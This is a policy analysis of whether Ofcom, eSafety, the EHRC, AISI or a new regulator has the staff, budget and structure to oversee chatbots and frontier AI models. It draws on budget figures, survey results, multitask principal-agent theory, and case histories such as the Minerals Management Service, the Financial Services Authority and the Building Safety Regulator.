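More than 100,000 services fall under the Act, which covers over 130 priority offences, according to the CADE Project's *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act*. That is at least 1,250 services for each person in compliance and enforcement. This average overstates the workload, because most of these services are small and Ofcom will never need to investigate them. But Ofcom still has to choose its cases, and investigating a tiny, very dangerous forum leaves it less time for Instagram.

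In the year to March 2026, its first with full online safety powers, Ofcom opened investigations into nearly 100 services and issued 18 fines, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). The fines brought in very little. The *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) record £47.1 million in penalties collected that year from all the industries Ofcom regulates. Telecoms companies paid 52% of this, and a £21 million fine on Royal Mail made up nearly all the rest. That leaves only about £1.6 million that could have come from broadcasting, video-sharing and online safety together.

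Cheshire has warned against judging a regulator by its fines. For example, millions of visits a day to pornography sites now require an age check, and most of these checks were introduced without a fine. Small companies can also refuse to pay. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, and 4chan's lawyer reportedly said it would pay "when pigs fly", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Ofcom leadership* (2025). Other companies blocked British users instead of complying, which at least protects most people in Britain. Extra staff would make little difference against a company like 4chan, and probably against some companion apps.

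Large companies comply more often, but they can afford to fight in court. During the week of Cheshire's October hearing, Ofcom's head of legal was in court as one of two Ofcom lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. Ofcom spent £4.6 million less than its budget in 2025–26, mainly because it did not need its reserves for court cases and unforeseen online safety costs. This suggests that money was not the main limit on its enforcement that year, though the court cases since then may have changed that.

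Ofcom's workload is still growing. Besides the 48-hour removal rule and the power over chatbots, the Crime and Policing Act creates a central registry of intimate images shared without consent and automatic notices to preserve data when a child dies, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*. The restrictions on social media for under-16s could begin in 2027, and chatbot regulation would start at about the same time. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, Ofcom promised Parliament a rapid assessment of how companies could check whether someone is over 16.

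Ofcom is already turning some work down. According to Darlington, Dame Melanie Dawes told MPs in May that Ofcom lacked the resources to produce guidance on online harms to men and boys to match its guidance on women and girls, and that doing so was not a priority.

### How Ofcom pays for online safety

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending, reviewed Ofcom's preparations in July 2023, three months before the Act became law, and thought Ofcom had made a good start. Ofcom had spent £56 million by March 2023 and expected the total to reach £169 million by March 2025. Its budgets for those two years, in the table below, account for the whole increase. The NAO could judge only Ofcom's preparations, because it was too early to test whether the work would make anyone safer.

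| Financial year | Online safety budget | Budget for core duties | Ofcom's total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | £41.6m | £139.1m | £180.7m |
| 2023–24 | £47.0m | £140.0m | £187.6m |
| 2024–25 | £66.0m | £140.5m | £213.5m |
| 2025–26 | £72.6m | £143.8m | £227.6m |

Online safety now takes almost a third of Ofcom's budget. Its core duties, such as telecoms, broadcasting and post, received 3% more cash in 2025–26 than three years earlier, so their funding has fallen after inflation. Ofcom attributes this to efficiency.

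Ofcom has so far funded its online safety work from radio spectrum licence fees, which mobile networks, broadcasters and taxi firms pay. In 2025–26 it kept £155.1 million of this income for spectrum management and other duties, including online safety. Most of that money would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, so in effect taxpayers have been funding the work. Ofcom is about to start charging the online companies it regulates instead.

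Even with income from fees, Ofcom's spending is capped. Cheshire assumed that a regulator funded by fees should not face a Treasury constraint, but when Darlington asked whether the Treasury could expect a request to raise the cap, he answered "a gentle request—you never know". If ministers want Ofcom to regulate chatbots properly, they will have to raise the cap as well as extend the law.

### What has changed for children

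The Act requires Ofcom to report on content harmful to children at least every three years, and Ofcom published the first *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) in October. According to *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026), Ofcom found that the new measures had not "significantly" changed how many children were suffering harm in the first nine months after the child safety duties began in July 2025.

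Ofcom tracks this partly with a regular survey of children aged 8 to 17 about what they remember seeing online. Two research companies run it, according to Ofcom's *Wave 2 survey Technical Report*. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences*, published in May 2026, compared a survey round from before the duties began with one from about four months afterwards. The Lisbon Council's *Service associated with recalled exposure to harmful content* gives the sample as 6,529 children. The researchers gave 11- to 17-year-olds a list of 18 to 20 types of harmful content and asked which ones they had seen in the past four weeks. They did not show the children any harmful content.

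| What children aged 11 to 17 remembered from the past four weeks | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any type of harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types, which companies must keep children from seeing | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Something inappropriate that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable (asked without a list) | 29% | 24% |

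Only the last row improved, and Ofcom thought it might point to a fall in the worst material. The survey could miss other improvements. It counts how many children saw harmful content, not how often, as EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) noted about the October finding. A girl who went from seeing a dozen extreme dieting videos a day to one a week would give the same answer both times.

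The survey also has no comparison group, because the duties applied to every child in Britain at once. Children's exposure might have risen even more without the Act. Publicity about online safety may also have made children quicker to notice and remember harmful content. Still, more of them told an adult about it (15%, up from 10%), which is good in itself.

The results are more worrying because companies did change some of what they do. Among children with a social media profile, 51% said a service had asked them to prove their age, up from 41%. Among those asked, face scans rose from 5% to 28%. Yet among children who had seen the most harmful types of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%. Ofcom seems to have had the staff and powers to get companies to introduce age checks, but children's overall exposure had not fallen.

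The comparison covers only services where users share content with each other, so it leaves out private conversations with chatbots. Over half of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI, and 11% of those had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". If Ofcom starts regulating standalone chatbots without a baseline survey of what they show children, it won't be able to tell whether its rules work.

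### Explanations for the lack of change

Witnesses to the House of Lords inquiry into the Act disagreed about how much of this was Ofcom's fault. Damian Collins, a former MP who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom had misread its powers. He said the Act requires companies to look for illegal content themselves instead of waiting for complaints, but that Ofcom's written evidence denied this. He contrasted the Act with Canada's new online safety law, which expressly states that companies do not have to search for such content.

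Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law at Essex University, thought Ofcom had concentrated on measures that Parliament had named, such as age checks and taking content down, and had done less with the general duty to make services safer by design. Sir Jeremy Wright also thought Ofcom could use the Act more effectively, but suggested that a lack of progress might not mean failure if the harms were multiplying. Wright and Woods helped develop the duty-of-care approach behind the Act, and Wright admitted that he was not the most impartial observer of it.

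Woods also said it is difficult to judge the system yet, because the codes took a long time to arrive and enforcement has only just begun. This is a reasonable defence for now, but supporters of a wider remit for Ofcom can't rely on it while also arguing that an existing regulator would act quickly on AI.

Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, was more critical of Ofcom. She told the Communications and Digital Committee in September that "children think it has made absolutely no difference", based on a survey that had reached 625,000 children and on visits around the country. She wanted Ofcom to issue bigger fines and get ahead of new harms such as nudify apps. But she also thought ministers had to give Ofcom "air cover". In her view, the Act, as Ofcom had interpreted it, focused too much on content and too little on features like algorithms.

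De Souza's strongest complaint was that outsiders could not check the risk assessments that companies send to Ofcom, which had refused her request to see them. A year earlier, Ofcom's Mark Bunting had told the Communications and Digital Committee that the industry had no standard for what safety looks like online, and that collecting data from companies about users' experiences was new for any regulator in this field.

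Most of these criticisms concern judgement and law, so more staff would not resolve them. If Collins is right, Parliament would need to make the duty clearer, and an AI regulator with cautious lawyers could make the same mistake. Staffing matters more for de Souza's point about getting ahead of harms. Cheshire told MPs in May that chatbots and nudify apps were "broadly predictable" when the Act came in, but a team busy writing codes and defending lawsuits has little time to predict harms.

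### eSafety and its single commissioner

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has less money than Ofcom's online safety team and arguably a wider range of duties. The Australian government's 2023 budget raised the office's core funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million (roughly £20 million) a year. Separate funding followed for particular duties, such as the social media age limit. In total, eSafety gets about as much per resident as Ofcom spends on online safety. But it has to deal with the same companies, including Meta, Google and TikTok, which have just as many lawyers and engineers whichever regulator they face.

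Since 2021 eSafety has taken on adult abuse, AI companions and the under-16 social media ban, and the duty of care will add more. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee lists risk assessments, research access, tools for users to control what they see, complaint and dispute processes, and notices ordering companies to delete links. Some of this work resembles Ofcom's, but eSafety also handles individual complaints about abuse, which Ofcom does not resolve. Victims of cyberbullying need an answer within days, so eSafety can't easily postpone that work when a big investigation begins.

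One commissioner has legal responsibility for all the work of Australia's online safety regulator. According to McConvey, the outgoing commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, did most of the work of putting the country's online safety laws into practice. This reliance on one person is the main reason for the October proposal to replace the single commissioner with a group. The independent review of the Online Safety Act had also recommended a commission with several members.

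A commission could divide the major decisions among its members, so that one might lead on children's accounts and another on AI services. It would also reduce the disruption when a commissioner leaves, as Inman Grant is about to do. However, several commissioners may take longer to decide than one, and it would be harder to know whom to blame for a bad decision. The change also would not give eSafety the engineers it needs to examine AI systems itself.

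### Smaller regulators

Britain's plan to leave most AI oversight to existing regulators depends on the EHRC, the equality regulator, as well as Ofcom. The EHRC has a budget of £17.1 million. Its chair, Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government set this figure in 2012 as the minimum the EHRC needed to perform its legal functions, and then froze it. She called this a 35% cut over ten years, and expected only a small cost-of-living increase for 2026–27. The EHRC had gained extra work in the meantime, including on the gender pay gap.

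The Equality and Human Rights Commission's whole budget is less than a quarter of what Ofcom spends on online safety. It can support an important court case, as it did for an Uber Eats driver, but it could hardly test the hiring software that thousands of employers use. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office was more optimistic about his own regulator. He said it could always do more with more money, but worked within its limits by choosing the cases where it would have the most impact.

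### AISI and the EU AI Office

In 2025, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, nearly as much as Ofcom's for online safety. It has no companies to supervise, complaints to answer or fines to defend in court, so it can devote nearly all of these resources to research and testing. The government also gave it access to large amounts of computing power, which a regulator would need to run its own tests on powerful models.

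AISI advertised salaries of roughly £65,000 to £145,000 for technical jobs in 2025. These are high for the British public sector but far below what leading AI companies pay. Its researchers seem to accept lower pay because they can study unreleased models and work on problems they think are important. Some came from those companies, including Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind.

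Ofcom spent £153.1 million on staff in 2025–26, or about £85,000 to £90,000 per employee, including pensions and other costs. This average includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it doesn't show what Ofcom offers machine learning engineers, but it suggests that matching AISI's top salaries for a large team would be expensive. Paying a newly hired engineer much more than an experienced investigator on the same case could also cause resentment.

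The European Commission's AI Office is a closer model for a regulator because it has both technical staff and enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, and reported more than 125 in 2025. These include lawyers, economists and policy officials, and some work on promoting AI in Europe, so the number who can test a frontier model is much smaller. The Commission hired the office's first technology specialists as contract staff on its ordinary pay scales, so it had less freedom than AISI to compete for them.

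If the EU needs an office the size of its AI Office to oversee a handful of large developers, Britain could not expect Ofcom to take on the same work with its present staff. But the AI Office could not replace Ofcom's 450 people either, since it does not have to check the age controls on thousands of small websites.

### Which skills are scarce

Policing what AI services show people mostly takes skills that online safety regulators already have. Investigators have to know how abusers use chatbots, child protection experts have to judge what is dangerous to a 13-year-old, and lawyers have to turn the evidence into a case. Regulators would also need engineers to test a companion app independently, instead of relying on the company's answers as eSafety did. The engineers would have to write thousands of realistic prompts, run them safely and measure how often the filters fail.

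Policing AI products in use requires people who know the field, and existing regulators already employ them. It also requires statisticians who can compare outcomes for different groups, but most of the methods for doing this are older than modern AI, and many universities teach them.

Overseeing frontier AI models takes the rarest skills. An examiner might have to work out whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, can break into a company's network, or would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models want to hire most of the few people who can do this. Security testers who have attacked real networks are also scarce, and some of the expertise on weapons is secret.

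Ofcom has about 100 technologists and 60 AI and machine learning experts, though the two groups may overlap. Breeze did not say how many work on online safety rather than telecoms or spectrum, or what skills they have. Someone who builds software to detect scam calls is an AI expert, but may never have examined a large language model. Sixty experts are probably enough to check the filters on a few dozen chatbots, but I am much less confident that they would be enough if they also had to examine the models.

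### Sharing experts or creating a specialist body

Regulators could share scarce experts instead of each trying to hire its own. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommended a common hub where regulators could pool knowledge, train staff and get independent advice. The institute had interviewed and surveyed regulators and found that they differed widely in their readiness for AI. Helen Margetts, who co-wrote the report, had told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that regulators already had a lot of expertise.

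The two views are compatible, because regulators may know their own fields well and still need help with AI. A hub could, for instance, lend the EHRC a statistician and an engineer for three months to examine a hiring tool, which would be much cheaper than employing a team all year. The engineer would then take what she had learned to the financial regulator, which might be looking at software from the same supplier.

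Britain has so far spent little on this. Ofcom's budget for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and its AI hub was £1.1 million in 2025–26, about a sixtieth of AISI's annual funding. The forum's members also contribute staff time.

Sharing experts between regulators works best for occasional, specialised tests, and less well for supervising the same company for years. If Ofcom borrows an engineer to investigate X and the medicines regulator then needs her for an urgent problem, somebody has to decide which regulator gets her. A regulator also needs enough knowledge of its own to ask the right questions and to defend the answers in court.

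Experts at a specialist body would not have to divide their time between AI and other duties, and they would have colleagues who understand their work, which helps with retention. A specialist body makes most sense for frontier models, where the same small team would examine a few developers repeatedly. For chatbots, an AI regulator would have to learn about the same products as Ofcom.

Using an existing regulator can also save money. Cheshire pointed out in May that Ofcom's different regulators share one set of corporate functions. When Ofcom absorbed the Phone-paid Services Authority, a small regulator of premium-rate phone services, it expected to save £6.7 million over five years. Ofcom also filled 42% of its vacancies from within in 2025–26, so it can move people to online safety as the work grows. Such moves are useful for investigators and lawyers, but an experienced spectrum engineer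 cannot learn to examine frontier models in a few months.

### Where a new body would find its staff

These figures are evidence that Ofcom, eSafety and the EHRC have too little capacity to oversee all of AI. They are much weaker evidence for creating a new regulator, which would start with no staff and compete with Ofcom and AISI for the same engineers, investigators and technology lawyers. The most obvious candidates would already work at one of those two bodies.

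If 40 of AISI's technical staff moved to a new British AI regulator, the regulator would look well staffed, but Britain would have no more experts than before. AISI might also have to stop some of its testing. Ministers could avoid this by turning AISI into the regulator, if they accepted the risk to its voluntary tests. Australia faces a similar choice about how closely its planned regulator works with its AI Safety Institute.

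A new body would add to the government's total expertise only if it attracted people who would not otherwise work for the government. AISI did this with higher pay, interesting work and a narrow purpose. A new regulator might find this harder, because much of its work would be carrying out inspections, issuing legal notices and preparing evidence for court, which many researchers would find dull. Higher salaries would help, but Parliament could also let Ofcom pay them.

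Ofcom has already found some of these people hard to recruit. It spent more on temporary staff in 2024–25, partly to cover short-term skills gaps in online safety. Another regulator recruiting at the same time would probably have made those gaps harder to fill.

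## What happens when a regulator is given a second job

Ofcom could have enough staff to cover both chatbots and frontier models and still put nearly all of them on chatbots. The standard explanation for this kind of choice is an economic model from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In the model, a "principal", such as an employer or a parliament, delegates several tasks to an "agent", such as an employee or a regulator, and can measure some of those tasks much better than others.

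### One agent, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a school system that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers who want the bonus will spend more time on what the test covers and less on everything else. Critics of such schemes argued for a fixed salary instead, and in the model that can be better even when the test is accurate.

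The principal cannot see the agent's effort, only a noisy measure of the results, and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus for measured results. If there are two tasks and only the first can be measured, the best bonus rate is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder for the agent as effort on it rises, and C₁₂ how much harder each task gets as effort on the other rises. r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

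The subtraction at the top of the formula matters most. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly to zero, however valuable the measured task is. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

In the strictest version of the model, the agent can move effort freely between the tasks, so any bonus on the measured task draws all the effort to it. A principal who needs both tasks done should then pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so an agent on a flat wage still works and has no reason to refuse the principal's preferred split of effort.

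We can apply the same logic to Ofcom with invented numbers. Suppose it has 100 staff-years to divide between age checks and the risks of AI models. Every four staff-years on age checks produce one fine. Model-risk work produces no fines, because success usually means an accident did not happen. Suppose also that the benefit to the public, in points, is 8√a + 6√m, where a is the staff-years on age checks and m the staff-years on model risk. Because of the square roots, each extra staff-year on a task adds less benefit than the one before.

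| Invented example | Age checks | Model risk | Fines | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 64 | 36 | 16 | 100 |
| Mild drift | 84 | 16 | 21 | 97 |
| Complete drift | 100 | 0 | 25 | 80 |
| Two separate bodies | 64 | 25, plus 11 on overheads | 16 | 94 |

If MPs judge Ofcom by its fines and nothing else keeps staff working on model risk, the strict version of the model ends in complete drift. Fines rise by more than half while the public loses a fifth of the benefit. Mild drift reduces the benefit by only about three points, which hardly justifies a reorganisation. In the last row, a separate body takes the 36 staff-years but needs 11 of them for its own managers, lawyers and computer systems. This does much better than complete drift and slightly worse than mild drift. A government choosing between one body and two therefore needs to know how severe the drift would be, which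 nobody has measured for Ofcom.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also argued that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to measure to another, even if the two are equally able. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that some tasks, such as working fast and working carefully, cannot be separated in this way.

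A cheaper remedy is to reward the measurable task less. A parliamentary committee could stop judging the regulator by the number of fines it issues, as Sir Ian Cheshire has urged MPs to do.

### Public agencies with several goals

Ofcom doesn't get a bonus for each fine, but Biber (2009) argued in *Too Many Things to Do* that the model still applies to regulators. Legislators can reward an agency with money or a wider remit, and punish it with budget cuts or unpleasant hearings. These tools are much cruder than pay, but agencies respond to them. Biber predicted that an agency would neglect a goal that is hard to measure if pursuing it interfered with an easily measured one. This can happen even if the agency wants exactly what the legislature wants and industry has no influence over it, so this kind of neglect is not evidence of capture.

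His main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the national forests for recreation, wildlife and water as well as timber. Timber is easy to measure. The Service set quotas for it, judged staff by whether they met them, and hired mostly foresters, whose profession focused on growing trees for harvest. It gave the other goals much more weight in the later 1980s and 1990s, after it had hired a wider range of people and lost lawsuits over the habitat of the northern spotted owl. But the ease of measuring timber only partly explains the delay. Members of Congress also pressed for more logging, and timber sales funded part of the Service's budget.

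Biber compared several remedies, which differ in how much they interfere with the agency. The third column below shows how each would apply if Ofcom also oversaw AI models.

| Remedy | American example | Equivalent for AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature takes a decision back | Since 1964 only Congress can create or abolish wilderness areas | Parliament decides which kinds of model to ban | Uses up the time that delegation was meant to save |
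| Split the agency | Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 | A separate regulator for models | The new bodies still have to co-ordinate |
| Change the agency from inside | Since 1970 agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects | Ofcom publishes regular assessments of model risk and hires people to write them | The agency may resist, or overcorrect |
| Let another agency comment | Wildlife agencies comment on licences for dams | AISI comments publicly on Ofcom's plans | Ofcom can ignore the comments |
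| Let another agency block decisions | The Endangered Species Act, which citizens can enforce in court | AISI sets a minimum standard that Ofcom must meet | Lawsuits and delay |

The environmental assessments are an added job that partly took hold. The agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists to write them, and these specialists gradually changed how their colleagues thought. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, later took on projects to restore the environment. The assessments worked better where lawsuits or politicians kept pressure on the agencies. Ofcom might change in a similar way if it had 20 model examiners on its permanent staff, though 20 people could also be easy to sideline.

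Checks that are too strong can stall decisions. Biber cites the Port of Oakland in California, where years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how the port could dredge San Francisco Bay. Several agencies could each block the project, and none had to weigh all the goals together. He also thought splitting an agency was often impractical because its tasks are closely connected. He wrote that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land.

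### Whether agencies with several functions do worse

Biber relied on case histories, and a few memorable failures can make a problem look more common than it is. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, who studies public policy at George Washington University, compared the failures with a much larger group of agencies. The book is based on his 2012 doctoral thesis of the same title, and the figures below come from the thesis.

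Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded almost every federal programme. Carrigan took the part of each grade that recorded whether the programme had met its goals, and combined the results into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies. He then compared agencies that both regulated and did other work, such as research or handing out grants, with all the rest.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
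|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored nine points below the others, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap stayed about the same after Carrigan allowed for the agencies' funding and for either their political leanings or their department.

Another result fits the multitask model less well. If mixed agencies were neglecting regulation in favour of easier work, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse than their other programmes, but the two scored about equally poorly, at 49 and 48. Carrigan found that staff in mixed agencies were somewhat less likely to be sure how their work related to the agency's goals, but this explained only part of the gap between mixed agencies and others. He thought that mixed agencies could make their goals clearer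 by keeping their functions apart, but would then lose the benefit of combining them.

This does not show that splitting the mixed agencies would have helped. Carrigan compared them with agencies that had simpler jobs, but ideally he would have compared them with pairs of agencies that divided the same jobs. In his formal model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), one agency can do better than two when work on competing goals needs close co-ordination.

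The scores have weaknesses too. George W. Bush's administration awarded them, and agencies with a more conservative reputation did better. Carrigan adjusted for this, but the difference in political leaning between the Labor Department and the Interior Department was worth about 11 points, more than the gap he was studying. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. Most importantly for Ofcom, the "second job" in this study was work other than regulation. The study did not test the effect of adding more regulation, which is what Ofcom would be doing if it took on chatbots.

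Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. The Social Security Administration ran well until the late 1970s, when it began evaluating disability claims. The new work brought it into conflict with people who had previously supported it, and nearly tore the agency apart.

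By this reasoning, policing both social networks and chatbots should not confuse Ofcom's staff much, because the aim in both cases is to make companies protect their users. The conflict between policing AI companies and helping them grow is more dangerous. British ministers moved towards it when they asked 19 regulators for plans to support AI innovation, and a new AI regulator with a duty to promote the industry would face it from the start.

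### The American offshore drilling regulator

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated the safety of offshore drilling, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. About a month later Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, announced that he was breaking up the agency. He said that its "three distinct and conflicting missions" had got in the way of its work, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The usual explanation is that MMS was lax about safety because more drilling meant more money.

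Carrigan examined how MMS worked and found only weak support for the claim that collecting revenue compromised its safety regulation. The accountants and the safety staff belonged to separate divisions, based mainly in different states. In 2008, 56% of the accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1% in Louisiana, while 69% of the engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. Official reviews in 2007 and 2008 criticised the divisions for sharing too little information. Their computer systems were not fully linked, and when an oil company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the correction to the revenue staff. The revenue division was probably not steering safety inspections if it could not get reliable production figures.

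The history of MMS makes it even less obvious that breaking it up was the cure. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected oil revenue so poorly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The Survey also shared responsibility for offshore leases with another agency, which caused delays and turf wars. The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 to fix these problems by bringing the functions together. The 2010 break-up separated them again because the merger had created problems of its own.

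The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, because the same division handled both and its staff worked closely together. Carrigan accepted that this made it possible to neglect safety, but he thought safety lost out mostly because politicians and the public wanted more drilling. A separate safety agency would have faced much of the same pressure. He did not rule out conflicting goals as a cause of the disaster, but he argued that people had overrated them and overlooked the need for co-ordination. When the government broke up the agency, the revenue staff moved out almost intact by October 2010, but separating safety from leasing took another year.

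### The Building Safety Regulator

In a more recent example from Britain, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. It put the new regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive, whose main work is workplace safety. Since 2023, developers have needed the regulator's approval before they start building a high-rise block, a stage known as gateway 2. The law allows 12 weeks for a decision, but in August 2025 the median approval for a new block took 43 weeks, according to Housing Today's *But regulator still doesn't meet statutory requirement as caseload grows* (2026).

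The government had announced reforms the previous month, including a new chair, a faster process that brought building inspectors and engineers directly into the regulator, and a move out of HSE to a new body under the housing ministry. The regulator moved on 27 January 2026, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Construct.law* (2026). By 31 August the median time for new blocks had fallen to 22 weeks, and the approval rate had risen from 39% to 92%. Approval times for repairs to the outside of existing buildings improved less, from 43 weeks to 33.

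Most of the Building Safety Regulator's improvement came before it left HSE or within weeks of the move, so extra inspectors are a more likely cause than a new parent body. In October 2025, while still inside HSE, the regulator reported 544 gateway 2 decisions, against 257 between January and March (Building Safety Regulator, 2025). The number of old applications for new blocks fell from 91 on 1 October to three on 25 February (Building Safety Regulator, 2026), and HSE was still in charge for most of that time. *Building control approval application data March 2026* (Building Safety Regulator, 2026) gives a median approval time of 22 weeks by the end of March for the unit that handles newer applications. Five months later, the median for new blocks was still 22 weeks.

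There is also little evidence that HSE's older work caused the delays. The regime was new, qualified people were scarce, and a 39% approval rate suggests that many developers did not know what the regulator wanted. An independent body would have had the same problems in 2023.

The regulator is still far from meeting the legal limit. Its target for March 2027 is 18 weeks for simple new buildings, six weeks longer than the law allows (Inside Housing, *BSR sets 12 and 18-week targets for remediation and Gateway 2 decisions*). Developers also need approval before people move in, and the median wait for that was 21 weeks from August to October 2026 (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data*, 2026).

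This is probably the closest British precedent for the prior approval that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants for high-risk AI systems. AI companies release new models every few months, so a 22-week wait would keep some models off the market until their successors were ready. Either Ofcom or a new body would need its examiners in place before the approval requirement began.

### The Financial Services Authority

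The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took on its full powers in December 2001 as the single regulator for most of Britain's financial industry. It checked both whether banks had enough capital and cash to survive losses (prudential supervision) and whether firms treated their customers fairly (conduct supervision).

In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. A year later the government began rescuing the Royal Bank of Scotland, at a cost of £45.5 billion. In its December 2011 report on that bank's failure, the FSA accepted that its supervisors had concentrated too much on conduct and too little on capital and liquidity. On 1 April 2013 the government replaced the FSA with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

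The FSA is the best British example of one job crowding out another, but it does not fit the simplest form of the theory, which predicts that the harder job to measure gets neglected. Supervising banks' capital should have been the easier job to measure, because banks report their capital regularly. It probably lost out because fewer people noticed the results. A customer who had been sold a bad pension could complain to an MP, but nobody thanked the FSA during a boom for preventing a bank failure. Overseeing the risks of AI models has the same disadvantage, because it is hard to get credit for preventing a disaster.

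Critics of American bank regulators made the opposite complaint after the same crisis. According to Carrigan, they thought the agencies had concentrated on their core roles and ignored consumer protection. In 2010 Congress moved that work to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but protected that job by adding a vice chairman to lead it. Neither conduct nor prudential work is bound to be neglected, so a government cannot assume that Ofcom would neglect AI, since Ofcom might neglect telecoms customers instead.

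The United States had many separate financial regulators in 2008 and still had a crisis, which also weakens the case that combining the jobs caused the British failure. A congressman pointed out afterwards that neither the New York branch of the Federal Reserve nor the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the investment bank Lehman Brothers from hiding its debts. The FSA had also worked under politicians who wanted light regulation, and two regulators would have faced the same pressure.

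The split did not end failures of conduct supervision either. London Capital & Finance, which sold risky bonds to ordinary savers, collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. An independent investigation strongly criticised the FCA, which was no longer distracted by the job of keeping the big banks solvent.

### Ofcom's founding merger

Governments reorganise agencies after disasters, so the agencies they reorganise are mostly ones that failed. Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission after years of complaints that it could not both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Japan did something similar after the meltdown at Fukushima in 2011. Combined regulators that work tolerably well do not prompt inquiries. Reorganisations can also look more effective than they are, because they usually begin when things are at their worst and some improvement would probably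 have followed anyway.

The 2003 merger of five regulators into Ofcom, by contrast, has lasted. No government has tried to undo it, even after Ofcom began regulating post and, in 2017, the BBC.

The merger made sense because the regulators' jobs overlapped. Companies were starting to sell phone, broadband and television services together, and broadcasters and mobile networks wanted the same radio frequencies. In 2013 Ofcom auctioned frequencies for 4G mobile services, some of which television had used, and raised £2.34 billion. It licensed both the broadcasters that were leaving those frequencies and the networks that were moving in, so it could plan the change as a whole. Two separate regulators could have coordinated the change, but each would have faced pressure from its own industry not to compromise.

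This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Nobody knows how the five older regulators would have done if they had stayed separate, and an organisation can survive without performing well. The budget for Ofcom's older duties has fallen after inflation as its online safety work has grown, so those duties may also have suffered in ways that are hard to see.

The 2003 merger also differed from what ministers now propose, because the five regulators brought experienced staff, working rules and knowledge of the companies with them. Online safety came to Ofcom as a new duty without any of these, and so would AI, for the most part. Merging AISI into Ofcom would be the closest way to repeat what worked in 2003, because AISI already has the people, but it would put AISI's voluntary tests at risk.

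### What carries over to AI

Adding chatbots to Ofcom's work looks fairly safe by these standards. The two jobs overlap in companies and skills, so in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms they are closer to complements, which make each other easier, than to rivals for the same hours. Both jobs also produce cases that MPs can count. The main exception is engineers' time, because an engineer testing a companion app cannot examine a pornography site's age checks at the same time.

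Overseeing frontier models is a much worse fit. The work shares few skills with online safety, its successes are invisible, and it would compete with child protection for attention. Ofcom's leaders will always have a good reason to deal with a child who was harmed this week before a model that might be dangerous next year. Even if each of those decisions is right, model oversight could end up with almost nobody working on it.

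A new AI regulator could have the same problem. At the Joint Committee's proposed body, handling complaints could crowd out the examination of models, as age checks might at Ofcom, because closed complaints would be easy to count. Australia's plan carries less of this risk because its regulator would deal only with frontier developers.

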